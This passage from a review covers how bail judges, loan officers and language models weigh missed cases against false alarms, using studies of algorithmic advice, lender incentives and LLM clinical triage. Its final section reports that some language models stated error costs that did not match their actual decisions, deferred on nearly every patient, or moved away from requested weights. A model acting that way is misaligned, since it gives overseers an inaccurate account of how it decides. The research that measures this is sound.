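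Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' departures from its advice raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, but that figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be under half.

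A rough calculation suggests that the defendants the judges detained were less risky on average than those they released, but this is uncertain. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those got into trouble. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 would have. The 17 detained defendants would then have added only 1.5 cases, a risk of about 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent among those released. But if the 14.7 is too low by two standard errors, the detained defendants' risk was about 21 per cent, which would make them riskier on average than those released.

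The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, but they might care about one more than the other. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who did better than the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the other judges don't seem to have given up accuracy for fairness.

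As in New York, a judge who is lenient because a defendant has a sick parent would look unskilled in this analysis. Such leniency is probably rarer in this city, because judges here usually decide from a written report before they speak to the defendant.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Individual estimates are noisy, so to study these judges the researchers formed a "high-skill" group of everyone with less than a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Some of this group may well do worse than it. The differences between judges aren't just luck, because a judge whose misconduct rate was predicted from earlier cases to be 1 point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases.

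High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and had similar experience and politics, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. When Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group from those inputs, the two models did about equally well. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the other judges did worse than theirs, as the New York judges had.

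The difference therefore seems to lie in how judges use information that the algorithm leaves out. Low-skill judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which helps much in predicting risk. They were easier on people whose report contained a warning, such as a threat to a victim, even though these warnings are useful for predicting risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

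Some of this "skill" may come from the release conditions judges set rather than from better prediction. High-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and they demanded money less often. The supervision and treatment may themselves have kept some defendants out of trouble.

Low-skill judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges' rate did not change. Across all the judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

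Angelova and colleagues think a vivid event makes judges overestimate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that the event may instead bring public scrutiny, which makes a lenient mistake worse for the judge. The first explanation is about judges' beliefs about risk and the second is about how they weigh errors, but release decisions alone are consistent with both. Under either explanation, an analyst who inferred a cost ratio from those few shifts would get an unusually high one, though the judge's views about justice may not have changed.

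### Recommendations that share the blame

Albright's study examines a change in Kentucky law. Court officers there phoned judges with the details of each case, which could include an algorithm's rating of the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended release without money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". The risk ratings stayed the same.

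With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges could already hear the risk rating, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they used it only as information about risk.

To estimate the effect on marginal cases, Albright compares defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it:

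| | Extra chance of lenient bail just below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points |
| After the law | 12.7 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

The gap before the law reflects the "high" label and a difference in past convictions, so subtracting it should leave the effect of the recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the rating. Albright estimates that they already did so in about 80 per cent of cases, and lowers the bottom of the range to 4.6 points to allow for the rest. Since only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, the recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common near the cut-off.

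The most informative cases are those of defendants accused of minor crimes who had no risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, but the defendants' chance of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright explains this with a model in which judges worry about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime (a false negative), everyone can see the mistake. Judges escape blame for false positives because of the selective labels problem: nobody can ever know that a person who was detained would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release moves some of the blame for a false negative to the legislature. New York judges, for example, have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

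Explanations other than blame also fit. Judges may have felt obliged to follow the legislature, or taken the law as a sign of how much risk the public would accept. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it, which could represent several such motives. Albright's results can't distinguish among these motives, but they are hard to explain by a change in beliefs about risk.

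An algorithm's recommendation can change the values an analyst infers from bail records even when the judge's view of justice stays the same. Suppose a judge believes that a missed court date is twice as bad as a needless detention, and finds the blame for a missed court date as unpleasant as another 4 needless detentions. The judge then weighs a missed court date 6 times as heavily as a needless detention, and detains anyone whose risk of missing court is above 14 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the ratio falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. An analyst with perfect data would infer a ratio of 6 before the recommendation and 4 after it, though the judge's view of justice corresponds to a ratio of 2 in both cases.

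Comparing the two periods would show that something other than that view affects the decisions, but not how much blame still contributes to the 4. A loan officer's pay and targets can similarly distort implied weights.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky's change came from a law, but researchers have also tested advice by giving it to judges in randomly chosen cases. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, takes a defendant's age and criminal history and scores the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge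 chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail.

The early data cover 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 74.8 per cent of cases without the advice and 74.4 per cent with it.

The same overall rate could still hide better or worse choices. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how the trial can reveal changes in both errors, even though nobody knows how many people on cash bail would have appeared in court on a signature bond. Applying their reasoning to the counts that Imai and colleagues published gives:

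| Share of all cases | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court (false negatives) | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Signature bond, appeared | 51.6% | 51.1% |

Randomisation should make the share of people who would appear in court on a signature bond the same in both columns. If the share who would appear and got a signature bond was about half a percentage point lower with the advice, the share who faced cash bail needlessly must have been about half a point higher. Both errors were therefore slightly more common with the advice, but the differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

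Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, although the judge agreed with the recommendation about 75 per cent of the time when shown it and 70 per cent when not. Following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have produced more false positives. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

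This result need not contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies used different judges and algorithms and also compared them differently. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge. In Wisconsin, the algorithm used its own threshold and recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge without advice demanded it in 25 per cent. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is too strict. Counting total mistakes also treats both kinds as equally bad, which assumes a cost ratio of 1.

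### Results for every pair of costs

Researchers can report which policy is better at each ratio instead of assuming a single one. Suppose that following the algorithm would add 80 false positives per 1,000 defendants and prevent 20 false negatives. Following it would then be better only for people whose ratio is above 4, meaning they consider a false negative more than four times as bad as a false positive. Readers who disagree about the ratio can see whether their disagreement changes which policy is better.

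Imai and colleagues do this for a grid of penalties. A correct decision scores 1. Failing to prevent a missed court date or new crime (a false negative) scores −c₀, and being needlessly harsh (a false positive) scores 1 − c₁. They describe c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1 as counting the bad outcome twice as heavily as needless harshness. However, a false negative then lowers the score from 1 to −2 and a false positive lowers it from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the two losses is 3. In general, the ratio is (1 + c₀) / c₁.

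For each pair of weights on a bad outcome and needless harshness, they estimate how many defendants should face cash bail and whether the judge's decisions or the algorithm's recommendations would score higher. Unless a bad outcome gets much more weight than needless harshness, a signature bond is best for the vast majority of defendants, and the judge's decisions, with or without the advice, score higher than the recommendations. The recommendations make sense only for someone who gives a bad outcome much more weight. These estimates assume that the file contains everything that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct. That may be false, since lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family. The trial's randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because it determined which cases the judge got advice on, not who got cash bail.

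Cash bail looks so unattractive partly because it often fails. The researchers estimate that of every 100 defendants, 67 would appear in court on a signature bond, 13 would appear only with some amount of cash bail and 20 would miss court either way. If high cash bail for everyone prevented those 13 failures and needlessly burdened the 67, it would be worthwhile only at a cost ratio above about 5. The usual threshold formula assumes that acting always prevents the problem, so it would treat all 33 failures as preventable and put the break-even ratio at about 2. Applying that formula to a judge who demands cash bail could therefore understate how heavily the judge weighs a missed court date.

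### Writing the costs down

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, build this point into the advice. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without conditions. A triage score also takes account of what will happen if the judge sets bail, and of how bad each decision would be in each case, which the designer has to state explicitly.

With two possible decisions, there are four kinds of defendant. The costs here are invented:

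| Kind of defendant | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (no new arrest either way) | 0 | 1 |
| Preventable (arrested only if released without bail) | 4 | 0 |
| Hopeless (arrested either way) | 4 | 4 |
| Backlash (arrested only if given cash bail) | 0 | 5 |

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 per cent risk of a new arrest if released. A cost ratio of 4 puts the ordinary threshold at 20 per cent, so a judge using only a risk score would set bail for both. Suppose also that bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 5 per cent but raise the second's to 35 per cent, perhaps because losing a job makes crime more likely. The expected cost of release is 1.2 for each defendant, while the expected cost of bail is 0.9 for the first and 2.1 for the second. The judge should therefore set bail for the first and release the second.

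Nobody can observe which of the four kinds a defendant is, because each defendant gets only one decision. The calculation is still possible because the table's 5 for backlash equals the 1 for needless bail plus the 4 for an arrest. When the values add up this way, the analyst needs only two numbers for each defendant, the risk with bail and the risk without it. A designer who thought that causing a crime through bail was worse than those two harms combined could not use this shortcut.

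Estimating even those two risks requires records of everything that influenced the judge. Imai, Shin and colleagues use a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from paper files, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' accounts of the arrests. The assumption that the records are complete is therefore more believable than in Wisconsin.

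The Utah data also show how much the advice depends on local rules for turning scores into recommendations. The recommendations were stricter than the judge in Wisconsin but far more lenient than the judges in Utah. Utah judges released about 18 per cent of defendants without bail when they had no advice and 24 per cent when they had it, while the rules recommended release for about 65 per cent. This small shift is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on judges. The effect was larger in Kentucky, where the recommendation came from the legislature. The Utah judges received the scores and the recommendation together, so the comparison can't show whether they changed their beliefs about risk or felt safer releasing people.

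Imai, Shin and colleagues evaluate decisions under several sets of weights, but they don't propose a score for any particular court. A court that wanted one would first have to agree on the numbers in the table, including how much worse it is to jail a safe defendant than a hopeless one.

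## Loan officers: when the weights follow the officer's incentives

A lender can work out much of what each kind of mistake costs from its accounts, whereas a court has to argue about how bad each one is. Refusing a borrower who would have repaid (a false positive) loses the interest, and lending to someone who defaults (a false negative) loses part of the money lent. An analyst can therefore calculate the cost ratio the lender should want without looking at any officer's decisions, then compare it with the ratio those decisions imply. To do something similar for lung scans, Abaluck and colleagues had to choose a value for a life.

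### A benchmark in money

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £10 and a default loses it £60. At a default risk of p, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 60 = 10 − 70p.

The expected profit on a loan is positive when p is below 10/70, so the lender should refuse anyone with a risk above 14.3 per cent. That threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of 6. An officer who refuses everyone above 7 per cent has a ratio of 0.93 / 0.07, which means treating a default as about 13 times as costly as a lost good loan. The lender gives up £300 in expected profit for every 100 applicants with a 10 per cent risk whom this officer turns away.

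The officer may dislike risk, or may think that applicants are twice as risky as they are. But pay could also explain the decisions. Suppose the officer earns £7 for each loan and loses part of the bonus for each default:

| Deduction for a default | Officer's gain if repaid | Officer's loss if not | Refuses above | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £7 | £93 | 7% | 13.3 |
| £49 | £7 | £42 | 14.3% | 6 |
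| £14 | £7 | £7 | 50% | 1 |

An officer who cares only about the bonus lends whenever the default risk is below £7 divided by the deduction. The same officer therefore looks timid with the £100 deduction and reckless with the £14 deduction. Only the £49 deduction gives the officer the lender's own ratio.

Loans differ in size, so no lender has exactly one ratio of error costs. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many practical uses the cost of an error depends on the case.

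### Examiners paid for early repayment

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British lender whose bonus scheme gave loan officers incentives that conflicted with its profits. It lent £200 to £2,000 at interest rates averaging about 600 per cent a year. Borrowers in good standing could top up their loan after a month, and most of the profit came from top-ups over the next year or two. Repayment of the original loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

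The lender paid its loan officers, called examiners, a salary and a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number in default within the first few months. Their pay didn't depend on long-run profit, which would have been hard to measure in time because 62 per cent of examiners left within six months.

The study covers 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. Each branch assigned applicants to examiners in rotation, though immigrants saw only examiners from their own background. The examiners could approve or refuse, but the lender set the amount and the interest rate. Dobbie and colleagues could therefore compare lenient and strict examiners to estimate what happened with marginal applicants, who got a loan only if they saw a lenient one. The cost ratios in the last column follow from the default rates:

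| Marginal applicants | Long-run profit | Default on first loan | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 | 45% | 1.2 |
| Immigrant | £767 | 43% | 1.3 |
| Younger | £340 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Older | £688 | 35% | 1.8 |
| Men | £171 | 51% | 0.9 |
| Women | £161 | 43% | 1.3 |

If examiners had maximised long-run profit, marginal applicants from every group would have been equally profitable. Instead, the lender earned £570 more from marginal immigrants than from marginal native-born applicants, and £348 more from marginal older applicants than from younger ones. The examiners were refusing immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than others they approved. Profits from men and women hardly differed. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly £230 to £910 for immigrants and £30 to £670 for older applicants, but both exclude zero.

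None of the differences between groups in defaults on first loans, the measure that determined the bonus, was statistically significant. Someone looking only at those defaults would conclude that examiners weighed errors in much the same way for immigrants and the native-born, while someone looking only at long-run profit from the same decisions would conclude that examiners held immigrants to a far higher standard.

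Comparing average profits would have missed most of the problem. The average immigrant borrower was only £102 more profitable than the average native-born one, and the average older borrower only £88 more profitable than the average younger one.

### How a bonus can look like prejudice

For some borrowers, early repayment is a poor predictor of later profit. A borrower with an irregular income may miss a payment in the second month, catch up, and then keep borrowing for two years. The lender profits from this borrower, but the examiner loses part of the bonus.

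Dobbie and colleagues build a model around this idea. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an examiner approves anyone who scores at least £100 on the short-run measure. For native-born applicants, each £1 of long-run profit adds 50p to that score. For immigrants, who may have less money to fall back on, it adds only 12.5p. The examiner then approves native-born applicants who will bring in at least £200 in the long run and immigrants who will bring in at least £800. These cutoffs are close to the estimated £197 and £767, even though the examiner neither dislikes immigrants nor misjudges them.

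Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. This lowered the default rate by 2.3 points but also lowered profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than refusing the extra people at random. Prejudice also seems an unlikely cause, because immigrants usually saw examiners from the same background. Experienced examiners did not show less bias, which suggests that the cause was not a false stereotype that people unlearn on the job.

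Other evidence is weaker than Dobbie and colleagues suggest. They conclude that decisions were unbiased on the short-run measure, but marginal older applicants were 14 points less likely to default than younger ones, with a margin of error of about 20 points. That is consistent with either no bias or a lot of it. They also describe examiners as nearly as good as an algorithm at reducing defaults, but with the same number of refusals the algorithm could have reduced them by 4.8 points, about twice as much as the examiners did.

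The model also requires immigrants and older people to be more profitable than others with the same risk of early default. Immigrants were more profitable by only £38 on average, and older people by only £24. These averages cover all applicants, not just marginal ones, so they are better evidence that marginal applicants differ in the required direction than of how large the difference is.

The method also assumes that a lenient examiner would approve everyone a strict one would. Dobbie and colleagues checked this assumption by nationality, age and sex, but the radiologists passed the same kind of check and still violated it. It seems odd that marginal applicants earned the lender £334 on average, compared with £267 for all borrowers. This could happen if examiners ignored long-run profit, but also if strict examiners were bad at choosing whom to refuse.

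### What happens when the pay changes

An employer can change a loan officer's pay and see whether the officer's decisions change, but researchers can't vary how much a judge fears blame after releasing someone or how much a doctor worries about being sued.

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) reports a controlled experiment in which a bank began paying some officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers made 31 per cent more loans, the loans were 15 per cent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 per cent. Yet the recorded characteristics of approved borrowers did not change, so someone reading only the files would not have seen the extra risk.

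These figures allow a rough estimate of the default rate on the marginal loans. Suppose the officers used to make 100 loans, of which 10 defaulted. They now make 131, of which 12.4 per cent, or about 16, default. The 31 extra loans therefore account for about 6 extra defaults, a default rate of roughly 20 per cent, twice the old average. A lower standard may not explain all of this increase, because the new pay also encouraged officers to find new applicants, who may have been riskier.

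Removing officers' discretion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines a lender that based its decisions on recorded facts alone but paid officers by volume. Officers increasingly re-entered applications until they passed the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. An analyst who trusted the final entries would underestimate the risk these officers were taking.

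Some banks deliberately give their staff opposing incentives. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) reports that most banks seem to reward loan officers for volume and make risk managers responsible for risk, then let the two sides argue. A cost ratio inferred from such a bank's loans reflects the outcome of that argument and may not match what anyone at the bank believes.

### Officers who can overrule a credit model

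A company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses uses an AI model with more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them.

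The officers didn't necessarily mind defaults much less than the model's designers did. The company had relied on the model alone until mid-2023. Then a cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers enough, and the model rejected so many applicants that the business couldn't grow. The company hired officers to approve more people, and displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in their meeting room.

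Whether the officers' changes made money depends on an assumption about what would have happened without them. In the 2025 version of the study, their decisions earned less than the model's recommendations, by an average of 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. A later version, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), puts the officers ahead by 0.2 per cent. The main change was the interest rate that the researchers assumed the company would have earned on money the model wouldn't have recommended lending.

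Neither figure tests the decision to overrule a refusal. When an officer approves a loan that the model recommended refusing and the borrower defaults, both versions compare the real loan with a hypothetical one on which the borrower defaults in the same way. The comparison therefore omits the main benefit of following the model, which is avoiding the default. Chen and colleagues also don't compare default rates for overruled and accepted recommendations.

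The study is more informative about when officers do better or worse. Their decisions added more profit when they had noted something the model couldn't easily use, such as a son's willingness to help pay the interest. The gain was about 1 percentage point smaller when the officer and the borrower came from the same province, and 0.7 points smaller when the officer had fallen behind colleagues in the number of approvals.

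In July 2024, the company began giving default rates the same weight as the number of approvals in officers' evaluations. In the 2026 version, the loss associated with a shared home province fell from 1.6 points to 0.3 after the change, while the loss associated with falling behind colleagues grew from 0.6 points to 0.9. The new evaluation may have made officers less willing to do favours without relieving the pressure to keep up. But other things may have changed in the same year, and the company had no comparison group.

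Randomised studies give clearer evidence on defaults, though they don't all involve overruling a model. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human or machine underwriting. The machine's loans had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate and earned 10.2 per cent more. The published version adds that the gap was wider where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues describe one such conflict, in which underwriters had an incentive to set prices too low to win the business.

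Human review has done better in other settings. In an experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of a group of firms offering trade credit more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, the extra freedom was associated with a larger reduction in credit risk. *Second Opinions* uses random checks at LendingClub, an American lending platform. Reviewers raised interest rates, and the size of their adjustments helped predict defaults even after accounting for the AI's predictions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) found that after the Covid pandemic began, default rates on American car loans rose for automated decisions relative to human ones, apparently because the models had been trained on data from calmer times.

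An officer's willingness to follow a model may also depend on what happens to officers who make mistakes. In *Gender and Credit Risk*, Reynal-Querol and Montalvo studied nearly half a million loans and found that female officers followed an expert system's recommendations more often than male officers did. The women's loans also had a delinquency rate about 15 per cent lower at the same risk score. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo found signs of gender bias in the punishment of mistakes, so these differences may reflect different incentives rather than women minding defaults more or judging risk better.

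### Applicants who never get a loan

The money benchmark doesn't remove the selective labels problem. Chen and colleagues have no data on people the officers refused, including those the model would have approved. Dobbie and colleagues can learn about applicants strict examiners refuse, because lenient examiners approved similar people, but they can't observe anyone every examiner would refuse.

They estimate that an algorithm choosing applicants by long-run profit would have earned the lender 21 per cent more per applicant. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they had to assume that rejected applicants resembled accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics, so the real gain may be smaller.

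Lenders can overlook these missing borrowers too. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on American mortgage lenders that save on wages by using remote loan officers. Working with a local officer raised approval rates by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing, and the extra loans were no riskier. The researchers think lenders notice the savings on wages more than the good loans they lose.

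A lender could approve a few refused applicants at random to learn how many would repay. In the earlier example, a loan to someone with a 20 per cent default risk loses £4 on average, so a test with 500 such loans would cost about £2,000. To learn as much about their false positives, courts would have to release people they considered dangerous, and hospitals would have to leave patients untreated when doctors thought they were ill. The lender's test would also harm some borrowers by leaving them with debts they couldn't pay.

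The lender's benchmark leaves out borrowers' losses. The £767 profit on a marginal immigrant in Britain means this person paid back £767 more than they borrowed. Dobbie and colleagues say the effects of such expensive credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown. Refusing these applicants was a costly mistake for the lender, but some of them may have been better off without the loan.

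## Language models making clinical decisions: whose weights do they apply

Patients and doctors now ask language models such as ChatGPT whether a symptom needs urgent care. A model's answers depend on how heavily it weighs a missed disease against a false alarm, whether or not its developers have considered that weighting. Researchers have begun to infer the weighting from the models' answers, as others have from doctors' decisions.

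Models are easier to study than doctors in that a researcher can ask for the probability of disease in one conversation and for a decision in another, which the model makes without access to the first conversation. Each decision then has a stated probability to go with it, which Manski wanted and medical records lack. Selective labels aren't a problem either, because comparing a model's decisions with its own probabilities doesn't require knowing which patients were ill.

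### From two thresholds to two ratios

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to four tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. They based the heart and diabetes cases on large American datasets, and the children's cases on probability models that clinicians had specified. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, running GPT-5 both with a lot of reasoning before each answer and with very little.

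For each patient, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative has a loss of 4 and deferring has a loss of 0.4. If the probability of disease is p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. Diagnosing then has the lowest expected loss when p is above 60 per cent, ruling out when p is below 10 per cent, and deferring in between.

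An analyst who sees those two thresholds can infer the losses assigned to deferral and to a false negative. At the upper threshold, deferring and diagnosing have the same expected loss, so the loss from deferral is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. At the lower threshold, deferring and ruling out have the same expected loss, so the loss from a false negative is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. Someone who saw only the lower threshold and applied the usual formula would have reported a ratio of 9 instead of 4. The same problem arises with doctors who can order tests.

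Language models don't switch cleanly from one action to another, so Yamin and colleagues fit a logit model, in which the action with the lowest expected cost is the most likely but not certain. The chance of each action is proportional to e^(−expected cost). At a 50 per cent probability of disease, the expected costs in the example are 0.5 for diagnosing, 2 for ruling out and 0.4 for deferring. The language model would diagnose 43 per cent of such patients, rule out disease in 10 per cent and defer on 47 per cent. If all the costs were ten times as large, it would defer on 73 per cent. The size of the costs therefore reflects how consistently the language model picks the action with the lowest expected cost, and only the ratios between them describe how it weighs the errors.

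### What the models recommend and what they do

Language models may also state one set of preferences and reveal another in their choices, as Gu, Wang and Han point out in *Alignment Revisited* (2025). To compare the two, Yamin and colleagues asked each model to put numbers on the three costs, first for the task in general and then for particular patients. They then checked how many of its decisions various sets of costs could explain, given the probabilities:

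| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs inferred when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, much reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with little reasoning matched fewer than a third of the decisions, which is worse than choosing among the three actions at random. All the models tended to state a higher cost ratio than the one they acted on.

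The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. In some tasks the models also deferred on almost every patient, which is easy to explain with any set of costs that makes the cost of deferral close to zero. In the diabetes task, the inferred costs explained 98.6 per cent of the decisions GPT-5 made with little reasoning, and its stated costs explained none. If a model always defers, its decisions show that it gives deferral a low cost but reveal very little about how it weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

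The gap doesn't quite show that the models' descriptions of their own behaviour are wrong, either. The researchers asked what the relative costs "should be", so the answers are closer to endorsed weights than to descriptions of behaviour. The two questions also differed on deferral: the one about costs described it as sending the patient for further testing, while the one about decisions only asked whether the model could decide. Still, a hospital can't learn how one of these models will decide by asking it what the costs should be.

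### Telling a model which weights to use

Yamin and colleagues also put specific error weights in the prompt and measured how far the inferred ratios moved towards them. They measured distance in multiples, so a model that starts at a ratio of 2 and has a target of 8 is halfway there at 4. They counted a model as roughly on target if its ratio moved 80 to 120 per cent of the way, which in this example is to between about 6 and 10.6.

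The ratios usually moved in the right direction. With extensive reasoning, GPT-5 was the most likely to land near the target, but its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of the settings tested. With little reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25 per cent and often stopped short of the target. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to overshoot. Moves in the wrong direction were more common for the ratio of false negatives to false positives than for the weight given to deferral.

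Putting a probability in the prompt also changed the weights that models applied to outcomes. If better information affected only a model's beliefs, the researchers could have predicted its benefit by replacing the model's probabilities with accurate ones and keeping the inferred weights fixed. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefits (−0.26). When the researchers also let the weights change, the correlation rose to 0.75. Models that saw a probability acted as if deferral carried a larger penalty than before, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate and should have added no information.

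English family doctors in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study also gave slightly fewer uncertain answers after seeing an algorithm's figure. For the language models, the effect is large enough that a cost ratio means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

All of this assumes that a model acts on the probability it states. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities, or averaging five answers, changed the typical inferred ratio by less than 3 per cent. But these checks can't detect a consistent bias. If a model states a 20 per cent risk but acts as if the risk were 10 per cent, the inferred ratio will be too low however many times the researchers repeat the question.

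### Emergency triage with newer models

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simpler choice, whether to send someone to an emergency department. It tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three levels of reasoning. These are the newest models in any of the studies here.

The patient descriptions came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In that test, the service identified only 48 per cent of clear emergencies and referred about 10 per cent of the people who didn't need emergency care. The newer models identified 94 to 100 per cent of the emergencies and referred 12 to 28 per cent of those who didn't need emergency care.

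ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. Like the other models, GPT-5-mini ranked the patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95 per cent of the time. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues therefore attribute much of the service's failure to how it weighed the errors, not to poor clinical judgement.

Their evidence for this is mixed. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50 per cent more emergencies with no increase in needless referrals. But a change in weights alone should increase both, because it only moves a decision maker along an ROC curve. The researchers accept that weights don't explain the whole gap, and suggest that the service may not have weighed errors consistently.

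The service's error rates don't show that it gave little weight to missed emergencies either. With 64 emergencies among the 576 descriptions, those rates amount to about 31 correct referrals and 51 needless ones. About 38 per cent of the people it referred were emergencies, compared with 7 per cent of those it didn't. If it referred the people most at risk, its threshold was between those two percentages, which puts its cost ratio between about 1.7 and 14.

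The implied ratio depends on how an emergency is defined. In a larger set of 1,248 descriptions, the researchers also counted borderline cases as emergencies, which made about half the patients emergencies. They report that GPT-5-mini caught 42 per cent of the emergencies in this set and needlessly referred 8 per cent of the other patients, which implies a ratio between 0.2 and 1.5.

Ratios based on the models' own probabilities don't depend on that definition. By this measure, the models' default weights ranged from moderately to strongly cautious about missed emergencies, and changed with the amount of reasoning. But most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Among patients given a 30 per cent chance of needing emergency care, for example, the share who needed it could be quite different from 30 per cent. A model whose probabilities are too low can apply a cautious ratio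 and still send home many people who need care.

The researchers then asked for seven different ratios, from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1:

| Models | Response to the requested ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with reasoning | followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | hardly changed |
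| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | moved the right way but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

These models followed instructions better than the models in the four diagnostic tasks, but this may not be only because they are newer. The triage question also had two possible answers instead of three, and the prompt told the model to minimise the expected cost.

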